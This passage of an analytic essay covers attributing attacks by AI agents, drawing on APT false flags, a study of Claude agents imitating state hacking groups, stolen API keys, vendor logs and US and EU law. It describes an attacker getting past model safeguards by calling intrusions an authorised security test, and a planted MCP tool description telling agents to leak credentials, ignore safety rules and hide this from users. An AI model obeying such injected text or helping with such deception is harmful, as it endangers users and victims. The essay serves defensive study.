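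Political events can also prompt attribution work. During an international crisis, analysts may look for an intrusion before they receive any alert. Their effort depends largely on the damage, and an organisation may not investigate a breach that seems harmless. A team of analysts is therefore unlikely to investigate when a customer-retention agent sends someone forty unwanted messages.

Lin's worked example is a 2013 report by Mandiant, a security company, on a group it called APT1. Mandiant linked seven years of espionage to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Much of the traffic came from addresses assigned to internet providers in Shanghai, where the unit was based, and most of the intruders' remote-control sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. The victims worked in industries that China had identified as strategic. Mandiant also found a memo about a special fibre-optic connection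 that state-owned China Telecom had provided for the unit. None of these clues was conclusive. Mandiant expressed high confidence but conceded that another well-resourced group of Chinese speakers could have been doing the same work near the unit's base.

A vendor may need only one record to identify the account behind an agent. If a victim received forty messages and one session contains all of them, in the same order and with matching times, the vendor does not need a theory about motives. Lin points out that fingerprints and typing rhythms can identify someone only if investigators have a database of known people to compare them with. A vendor's log is already such a database for text, with an account attached to every entry. Analysts who track hacking groups have to build their database from earlier attacks, so a mistake about one attack can affect later judgements.

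*A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) describes speed and scale as the main limits of methods in which experts compare an attack with catalogues of past behaviour. A vendor's search for exact text has neither problem, but a search for writing habits or page topics still requires weighing uncertain evidence.

### Planted clues

An attacker can also plant clues that point to someone else. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of the Lazarus Group, which hacks for North Korea. One sample contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, and this record matched the one in a known Lazarus program. Researchers at Kaspersky, a security company, found that those tools could not have built the Olympic sample, so somebody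 had copied the record to mislead investigators. In 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

*An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) describes InCA (Intelligent Cyber Attribution), an attempt to formalise reasoning from conflicting evidence of this sort. InCA keeps evidence separate from the conclusions analysts draw from it. Its environmental model holds the evidence, with a range of probabilities for each statement, and its analytical model holds possible conclusions, which may contradict each other.

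One example of InCA involves a computer worm and three fictional countries. A malware sample certainly came from an address belonging to Baja, but it may also contain a hint that Mojave created it. To judge whether Baja could have made the worm, analysts consider its technical resources. The probability that Baja has a government cybersecurity laboratory is between 0.7 and 0.9, as is the probability that it has at least two leading technical universities. If these facts were independent, the probability that at least one is true would be between 0.91 and 0.99. InCA considers every probability distribution that fits the evidence, including those in which the facts are not independent, and finds the lowest and highest possible probabilities, which here are 0.7 and 1. The lower figure applies if Baja must have either both the laboratory and the universities or neither.

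InCA then builds arguments from the evidence. Nothing can contradict a fact or a strict rule, but a presumption or a "defeasible" rule holds only until a stronger argument defeats it. The system compares the arguments and reports the undefeated ones, along with the steps that led to each conclusion. A stronger argument can always defeat the claim that a particular country carried out an operation, no matter how much evidence supports that claim.

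In the Olympic case, the argument that the build record pointed to North Korea would have failed once an analyst added that the record did not match the program. But InCA could not have discovered the forgery on its own. People still have to find the contrary evidence and decide how probable each statement is.

### AI agents that imitate hacking groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes this kind of imitation easy. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled and patient hacking group that usually works for a state. The researchers instructed agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like five such groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus. APT44 belongs to the military intelligence unit that US prosecutors blame for Olympic Destroyer, so one of these groups had apparently imitated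 another in that attack.

The instructions for each persona came from the group's page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. Each persona attacked two practice networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a hospital organisation and a government agency. Another AI agent defended the network and had a 30-minute head start. Balassone and colleagues ran each pairing of persona and network twice, once with Opus 4.6 as the defender and once with a smaller model called alias2-mini, making 20 campaigns. The attackers took over two to 12 machines in each of the ten campaigns against the company network. The other network was divided into well-separated segments, and all ten attacks on it failed or ended in stalemate.

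To measure similarity, they had a language model match the actions in the logs to techniques in the catalogue, and a person checked the results. They then calculated how many of the techniques that each persona used appear in the real group's profile:

| Persona | Techniques used | In the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
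| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that an individual with an AI agent can now pass for a state's hackers, and that this undermines attribution based on techniques. They also found that the personas behaved much alike. According to the paper, every campaign began with scanning, a search for network services, and password guessing, although its full list of eight techniques for one campaign omits scanning. In eight of the ten attacks on the company, agents took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing computers remotely, and sent commands through it. None of the groups' profiles describes this tactic.

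The percentages don't show that anyone would mistake the agents for the real groups. Each profile lists dozens of techniques, many of them common, so an ordinary intruder might score well too. All 20 campaigns used a persona, so there was no ordinary agent for comparison. The published scores compare each persona only with its own group. If the APT28 agents had matched the Lazarus profile just as well, the persona would have made little difference. No analysts tried to name the groups from the logs without already knowing the answers.

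The personas were even harder to tell apart than the paper suggests. It says they diverged once they were deep inside the company's network, and it associates APT28 with pass-the-hash (logging in with a stolen, scrambled form of a password), APT29 with DCSync (tricking a network's central server into sending password data), and APT41 with tampering with login software to capture passwords. But its detailed results also list pass-the-hash for APT41, APT44 and Lazarus, DCSync for APT44, and login tampering for APT28.

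This is better evidence that agents look alike than that they are convincing impostors. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents left footprints with little resemblance to their assigned profiles, having used only 4–34% of the techniques that could have worked on these networks. An analyst examining one of these attacks might reasonably conclude only that an AI agent was responsible.

Some of the attackers' similarity probably comes from the experiment's design. They all used the same model and surrounding software, and they found the same weaknesses. Velociraptor was easy to take over because it had preset passwords, which a human intruder would also have tried. A preliminary test with different software reproduced distinctive behaviour for APT28 and APT29. Balassone and colleagues have not tested other attacking models, and they acknowledge that their agents made no custom malware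 and did little to hide their tracks. Analysts often compare custom malware, as they did with Olympic Destroyer.

### Evidence that does not depend on technique

In record linkage terms, imitation reduces the weight of a clue. If a combination of techniques appears in 70% of one group's attacks and 1% of everyone else's, finding it adds log₂(0.7 / 0.01), or 6.1 bits, of evidence against the group. If one in ten of the other attacks comes from an agent that imitates the group and shows the combination just as often, the 1% becomes 7.9% and the evidence falls to 3.1 bits. A fairly small number of imitators can therefore greatly weaken this kind of evidence, while leaving other kinds unchanged.

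*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also expects attackers who share AI tools to be harder to tell apart, and suggests that an agent could write scripts in a known group's style. But it points out that political tensions and motives would remain as clues. The trail of money or stolen data and the ownership of the servers that control an attack might also remain. The practice networks in *Synthetic APTs* offered almost none of this evidence, because nobody selected a victim for political reasons, received a payment or sold what the agents stole.

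Money is probably the hardest of these clues to fake. Clark and Landau note that spam can lead investigators to a merchant, because the merchant has to collect payment. Likewise, a gang that imitates Lazarus to steal cryptocurrency still has to receive it somewhere. Targets are easier to fake, but an impostor has to attack victims that the real group would want, who may not be the ones the impostor wants. Stolen documents also have to reach the thief, although Clark and Landau warn that investigators may be unable to trace them if another country uses them in its military planning.

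Control servers may become less useful as evidence. An attacker can hijack one that another group has used, and an agent that makes its own decisions may not need one. But an agent that uses a hosted model still has to send the vendor a request before each decision.

AI also affects what analysts can infer about an attacker's resources. *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) organises its reasoning around Rid and Buchanan's three levels and includes the rule that an attacker who uses a zero-day has high resources. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. Balassone and colleagues cite a report by Google's threat intelligence group of the first documented case in which AI developed an attack on such a flaw. As developing these attacks takes fewer resources, a zero-day will be weaker evidence that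 a state was involved.

### Separate findings for the system, the deployer and the commander

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, set out a framework for cyber operations that AI systems initiate on behalf of states. It calls for three separate findings:

A_total = (A_tech, A_op, A_cmd).

Technical, operational and command attribution each need separate proof. Technical attribution establishes which state's system acted, and requires several independent clues that agree. Operational attribution uses a record of the system's deployment to identify the unit or commander who configured and activated it. Command attribution establishes that the commander who authorised the system knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful ones.

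They apply the framework to three past operations:

| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Strong | Not established | Not established |
| NotPetya (2017) | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable on public evidence |

Malik and colleagues consider the attribution of Stuxnet to a joint US-Israeli operation well supported, but no public document identifies who authorised it. NotPetya was destructive malware that spread far beyond Ukraine and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. To link it to Russia, they rely on a US indictment that cites code from earlier Russian operations and overlapping infrastructure. They also count its use of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, but this is weak evidence by itself because the tool is publicly available. Nobody outside the Russian government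 knows who approved NotPetya's spread to other countries.

Volt Typhoon was a long intrusion into American infrastructure. The intruders mostly used software already on the victims' computers, so investigators had few distinctive techniques to identify them by, but the US cybersecurity agency still attributed the campaign to China.

These cases show why the findings should be separate, but they provide little evidence about AI agents. Stuxnet and NotPetya were self-spreading programs that predate today's language models. Malik and colleagues describe Volt Typhoon's movement through networks as AI-driven, but human intruders also use the technique they cite. Records of who gave the orders are missing because of government secrecy, which predates AI.

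*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reviews eleven operations and finds fairly strong technical attribution but almost no accountability. It also argues that autonomy does little to change a state's own responsibility. If a state's military deploys a system, international law treats the system's acts as acts of the state, whether a person or a machine carried them out.

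An account link would be most useful for operational attribution. The vendor's log contains the agent's standing instructions and when someone started it, which make a partial deployment record. The instructions could also help establish what a commander expected the agent to do. But they would not identify the commander, and a military unit could have bought the account through a front company.

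### The record at the vendor

Anthropic's investigation of a 2025 espionage campaign shows how a vendor's records can help with attribution even when an attacker uses a common tool. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, according to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work, from scouting networks to preparing stolen data, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Their targets included technology, finance and chemical companies as well as government bodies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

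Anthropic could use its own records to link the activity to accounts. Naming China was a graded judgement of the kind that Rid and Buchanan describe, and account records alone would rarely justify it. The case did not test whether a vendor can start from a victim's evidence and find the right session, because the investigation began with activity Anthropic itself had noticed.

A vendor can track a group without knowing who its members are. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups, lists the espionage group as GTG-1002 and gives 37 similar labels for Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Security companies track groups in a similar way, using evidence from victims. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* includes a temporary stage between grouping related attacks and giving the group a final name, so that analysts do not settle on a culprit too early.

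The vendor's record could also expose a false flag. In *Synthetic APTs*, the attackers' standing instructions named the group to imitate. Opus 4.6 is a hosted model, so if the host kept the text, its log would have contained those instructions, even if the attack fooled the victim. An operator could avoid this by using a private model. Balassone and colleagues used alias2-mini, which organisations can run on their own hardware, only as a defender, so they did not test how well it could imitate a hacking group.

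AI can thus make it harder for victims to tell attackers apart, while making some attackers easier for the AI vendor to find. Finding the account is usually enough to stop an attack in progress, so for that purpose the vendor's records should more than make up for less distinctive techniques. The records help less in naming a state, because the account may belong to a front and analysts still need evidence of who was behind it. If the attackers run their own model, investigators have no vendor records to make up for the loss of distinctive techniques. States have the money to run their own models and the strongest reasons to hide, but the group in Anthropic's report used a hosted model.

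## From an account to a responsible person

A vendor can identify the right session and account and still name someone who did nothing wrong. Anyone who has an account's API key, the secret string sent with each model call, can make calls under that account. Sometimes the account holder deployed the agent, but someone else wrote the text that made it do harm.

Planting more canaries won't solve this. Suppose, for illustration, that a match is 99.9% certain to have found the right account, but one in five harmful agents runs on stolen access. The account holder is then the attacker only about 80% of the time. Attackers clearly want what these systems hold. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that decoy servers run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software in the first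 quarter of 2026, and 6.2 million in the third.

### A developer's copied installation

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who took over a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and used it to attack others. Before cleaning the server, the friend downloaded the attacker's working directory, which contained two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The material documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

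The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer, who used it on a rented server to design websites. An intruder broke into that server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the attacker copied all its contents to another machine. The logs record both the developer and the attacker using the same installation. The attacker also had archives of other people's Claude installations, which suggested to the researchers that the attacker routinely worked this way, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

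If the copy still used the developer's login, an account search would have led to the developer. But the attacker carelessly left evidence that pointed to someone else. Help Net Security reports that the attacker asked Claude to help edit a résumé that gave a full name, location and LinkedIn profile, and later confirmed a home IP address to the agent. From this and other evidence, the researchers believe the attacker is a young man in Addis Ababa.

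The researchers found these clues on the hijacked server. The attacker had typed them into a hosted model, so if Anthropic kept the text, the clues were also in its log, under the developer's account. A reviewer who finds a match should therefore check the account's sessions for signs of a second user. A résumé alone would be weak evidence, since an attacker could upload somebody else's.

The vendors' own safeguards flagged little of this, because the attacker described the work as an authorised security test. Across all the sessions, Claude reported nine policy violations and Codex one. A reviewer reading the log would have seen the same description and would have needed the victims' complaints to know it was false.

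Investigators can also find such records without a vendor's help. Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected many prompt logs that Claude Code, Codex and similar programs leave on the computers where they run. The logs record what the user asked for, regardless of who owned the account.

### Keys in a shared pool

From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoys captured requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI to test computer security by attempting break-ins. CJ Moses of Amazon reported that the requests included the agents' operating memory from real attacks.

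Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes how the largest campaign stole access to AI models. The agents looked for exposed AI applications and gateways (programs that pass on model calls for many users). They extracted the API keys, checked that each one worked and added it to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to pay for the model calls they needed to steal more keys.

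An account search would have identified the organisations that lost the keys, possibly several at once. If an agent's program changed keys halfway through a conversation and then sent the whole conversation again, the same canary would appear under two accounts, perhaps at different vendors. Unrelated customers rarely send the same long conversation, so a reviewer who found one under several accounts should suspect stolen keys.

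Amazon learned about the agents another way, through some of its decoys that imitated services providing access to language models. The agents sent these decoys the kind of input that a vendor normally receives, so Amazon obtained the vendor's half of the record without searching any customer's log. This works only on agents that try to use model access they find exposed on the internet.

The captured material did not identify a person. Amazon attributed the campaigns, with moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China. It cited prompts in simplified Chinese, Chinese time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. The operators' instructions also excluded targets in mainland China and required agents to send their traffic through proxies.

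Decoy keys can catch thieves more directly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes servers that offered fake Amazon credentials. Over six days, six machines on Google Cloud took 53 of them and tried each on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, within ten seconds of stealing it. No honest customer has a reason to use a decoy key, so its use points to a thief rather than an innocent account holder. In this case the next step would be to ask Google who had rented the machines, though that account could be stolen too. The thieves also made their requests look like visits from the web crawlers of well-known AI companies, so the name a visitor gives is poor evidence of which vendor to ask.

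### Three weeks on METR's account

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw had silently disabled the server's login page. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

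If one of the attacker's sessions had harmed somebody, an account search would have led to METR. A search that also returned the particular key used would have been much more useful, because it could have led METR to the exposed server. The attacker had added their own login key to that server so they could return. That login key, the addresses they connected from and the text of the stolen sessions could all have helped to identify the attacker, but METR did not name anyone in its description of the incident.

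METR says it took so long to notice because its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the vendor had rejected for exceeding limits, and its credits were free, so there was no bill to draw attention to the usage. If the rate was steady, the attacker used about $200,000 of credits a week, and a warning after the first week would have saved two thirds of the total.

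### Resold access

There is also a market for stolen keys. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* cites findings by the security research team Unit 42 that criminals feed keys into grey-market proxy services within minutes of stealing them. One victim incurred nearly $1 million in charges. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims*, which draws on work by FortiGuard Labs, reports that sellers offer stolen access on Telegram and Discord as discounted chatbot subscriptions.

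An agent that uses such a service has at least three parties behind it: the owner of the key, the seller and the buyer. The vendor's log lists the owner, who probably doesn't know of the other two. Other sessions under the same key may belong to buyers who only wanted a cheap chatbot. Investigators would need the seller's records, if any exist, to identify the buyer who ran the agent.

Lawful resellers and company gateways can at least search their own records to identify the user. If they kept no records, the vendor may have to choose between leaving the agent running and cutting off everyone who shares the account.

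Calls made with stolen credentials can sometimes be distinguished from legitimate ones, although Rankiteo says they cannot. The key is the same, but the address, working hours, volume and subject of the calls may all change. METR eventually recognised the theft from a large rise in usage that its own evaluations did not explain.

### Invented customers and identity checks

An attacker can also open an account under a false name. Suspending the account still stops the attacker, but the vendor has the wrong personal details. The account's login addresses, payments and other sessions may provide better clues to the attacker's identity than the registration form.

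Vendors now restrict some models to customers who pass know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks use. METR mentions such restrictions in its account of the theft. A verified name makes it more likely that a warning will reach a real person and that police will have someone to question. If the vendor also limits how many accounts one person can verify, an attacker whose account is suspended can't simply open another.

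The checks are weak evidence of who made a particular call. A thief who uses a verified customer's key appears to be that customer, and a reseller's verification does not cover its customers. Criminals also attack the checks. One of the ARTEX campaigns aimed to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges by feeding live deepfake video into them, and a model vendor that verifies customers by webcam would face the same threat.

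Stricter checks also make verified accounts more attractive to thieves. METR came under attack again in May 2026, from people who seemed to want money and may have sought access to the most advanced models. Its experience suggests that guarding the more powerful keys separately would partly address this problem. The key stolen in March gave access only to public models, because METR keeps credentials for unreleased models and models without safeguards behind stricter barriers.

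### An honest operator's agent

An agent may also do harm because of prompt injection, an attack that places malicious instructions in text the agent reads. In one example from Chocron and colleagues, a browsing agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and starts sending out private data. They classify this harm as unintentional because the operator had a legitimate purpose.

In August 2026, an intruder attempted a similar attack on one of Amazon's decoys, an MCP server, which offers tools to agents through a widely used standard. The intruder tried to upload false tool descriptions containing instructions for visiting agents to send their credentials to an outside server, write ransomware or ignore their safety rules. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that the instructions included the line "Do not show this message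 to the user". Amazon found no agent that had loaded the descriptions, and it thought the intruder was probably testing the technique.

If an honest company's agent had obeyed the malicious text, an account search would have led to the company. The company might share the blame for giving its agent too much freedom, but it would not have planned the attack. The vendor's log of the agent's sessions would help investigators find the attacker. It would contain the text, including the address of the server that was to receive the stolen credentials, and would probably show where the agent had found it.

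The attacker's text also works as a lexical canary. The vendor could search its log for the same words to find other agents that had read them and warn their operators, even if nobody knew who wrote them. A dishonest operator could plant such text as an excuse, so reviewers should check whether the agent began misbehaving before it read the text.

### Stopping the agent without knowing the attacker

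In all these cases, the vendor can act on the account link without knowing who the attacker is. It can revoke a stolen key, pause a hijacked session or tell a reseller which call to investigate. Revoking one key is usually better than suspending the whole account. In METR's case, a suspension would also have stopped METR's own research.

Revoking a stolen key is less effective when the agent has a pool of them, because it can continue with the next one. But if the agent stays with the same vendor and resends its conversation history, the vendor can search for that conversation under other accounts and revoke those keys too.

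The account holder can also help the vendor. The developer whose installation the attacker copied could have said which sessions were genuine, and METR could have examined the exposed server. But a guilty operator may claim that somebody stole the key, so the vendor needs to check the claim against its records. A sudden change of address and subject would support the claim, but a history of similar calls from the same place since the account opened would not.

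### Acting on a match and disclosing a name

Under the protocol, the vendor can act on its matches itself or return them to the authority. If the vendor withholds names until a court orders disclosure, this guards against impostors and also protects account holders who are victims of theft. Until then, the vendor could tell the authority how many sessions matched and give each one a reference number.

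The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a company that searches its own records for its own reasons. But if police ask for the search, a court may decide that the company was acting for the government, in which case the amendment's limits apply.

A police request to search for canaries also differs from an ordinary warrant, which concerns a known suspect. It is closer to what the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, calls a reverse warrant. Police start with facts about a crime, such as its time and place, and compel a technology company to provide data on the users who fit them. Geofence warrants cover users whose phones were near a place at a certain time, and keyword warrants cover users who searched for certain words. Fortune (2026) reports that police have used keyword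 warrants to investigate bombings in Texas and a fatal arson in Colorado. The 2025 warrant to OpenAI applied the same idea to a chatbot, seeking the identity of whoever had entered two prompts.

### What *Chatrie* decided

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019. Police had seen on video that the robber appeared to be using a phone, so they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's location records. It had three steps:

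1. Google provided anonymised data on phones within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
2. Police chose some of those phones, and Google provided two hours of their movements, including movements outside the area.
3. Police narrowed the list again, and Google identified three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

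On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that obtaining these records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. The second argument rests on the third-party doctrine, which dates from 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that people who use ordinary phone services are not sharing their information in the usual sense.

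The Court left the warrant's validity to a lower court, which must examine each step for probable cause (good reason to expect evidence of a crime) and a sufficiently precise description of the search. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the ruling is unlikely to help Chatrie, because US courts generally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant later found defective. It also says nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all.

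The law on keyword searches is less certain. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Overview of Commonwealth v. Kurtz* describes a December 2025 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. Colorado's highest court had taken the opposite view. NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, argues that lawyers should revisit rulings like Pennsylvania's after *Chatrie*, and that AI prompts deserve the same protection as search terms. NACDL represents one side in such cases, but the UNC analysis also argues that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information.

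Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a two-part test of whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the user shared them so that the company itself could see or use them. A person's conversations with a chatbot may be as revealing as a diary, unlike the logs of a program that collects kettle prices. On the second part, customers want the vendor's model to process their text, but few want its staff to read it. Police who want a canary search would be wise to get a warrant, since a vendor's log contains both sensitive and routine sessions and nobody can tell in advance which will match.

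A judge would then have to decide how much cause the police need. Laperruque and Ringrose describe a strict standard that would require police to have probable cause to believe that everyone inside a geofence had committed the crime. During the hearing, Justice Kavanaugh suggested a looser standard that would require only that everyone there be a likely suspect or witness.

Neither standard suits a search for common properties. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, about 230 customers' sessions matched by chance. Those customers had never come across the agent or the marked page, so they were neither suspects nor witnesses. A search for a random string is much more likely to meet the looser standard, because nearly every session containing the string will have received the planted text. If courts follow this reasoning, the false-positive rate could determine whether a search is lawful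 as well as useful.

Justice Jackson would have gone further than the majority and found the search of Chatrie's data unlawful, because police and Google narrowed the list without a judge's supervision. A canary warrant could meet that objection by requiring a judge's approval each time the authority wanted to learn more about a matching session.

### European data-protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers companies as well as most public bodies, so a vendor needs a legal basis even for a search it starts itself. Preventing fraud or abuse can be a legitimate interest, but the vendor must weigh it against the interests of the people whose data it searches, most of whom have nothing to do with the case. This is another reason to prefer a brief search for a random string to continual profiling.

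The vendor must also use only the personal data it needs and keep them only as long as necessary. If the search is likely to pose a high risk to people, the vendor must assess that risk beforehand. When a vendor handles personal data on a business customer's behalf, it may normally use them only as the customer has instructed, so the contract should allow searches for abuse. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, so a human reviewer should examine a match before the vendor suspends an individual's account.

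European police can demand data under national or EU law, but a victim has no general right to the responsible person's name. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a trolleybus company that wanted to sue a taxi passenger whose door had damaged one of its vehicles. The court held that the data-protection law that preceded the current regulation allowed disclosure of the passenger's identity on the basis of national law but did not require it.

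### Victims and anonymous operators

Chocron and colleagues argue that attribution would give victims a way to seek recourse that they now lack. They accept that investigators can solve individual cases with existing methods, so attribution would most help people whose losses are too small to justify an investigation, such as the recipient of forty unwanted messages.

The same change would make it easy to identify people who have done nothing wrong. One reason *Chatrie* gives for protecting location records is that police can now reconstruct people's movements "at the click of a button", whereas following somebody once took so much work that they rarely did it. Suppose a reporter runs an agent that collects public notices from a city's website. The city can put a canary on any page, and its police force is a genuine authority. If the police asked for the identity of the agent's owner, their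 request would come from the right email address and refer to real traffic.

Chocron and colleagues want requests to be authenticated and audited, and they want the vendor's abuse or legal staff to review each match before acting on it. The vendor runs the search internally, so the authority does not see unrelated customers' text. Ordinary operators do not have to register their agents or reveal their identities as they work. This approach is less intrusive than attaching an identity to every agent's actions.

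These safeguards would not necessarily protect the reporter, because the city is an authorised party and the match would be correct. Asking for evidence of harm would help here as well as against impostors, and disclosing a name should require an independent judge's approval. Telling the account holder afterwards, once it could no longer damage an investigation, would give them a chance to object.

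Many victims can get what they need without learning the account holder's name. The vendor could forward a complaint to the account holder, let them reply anonymously, and suspend the agent if they ignored it. That would settle most accidents, including the price-monitoring agent that overloads somebody else's service. A victim who wants compensation needs a defendant, and a court could order the vendor to identify one.

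The vendor should then also disclose any sign that somebody else was using the account. Without that information, the 14 companies in the OALABS case might have sued a web developer whose server the attacker had also broken into.
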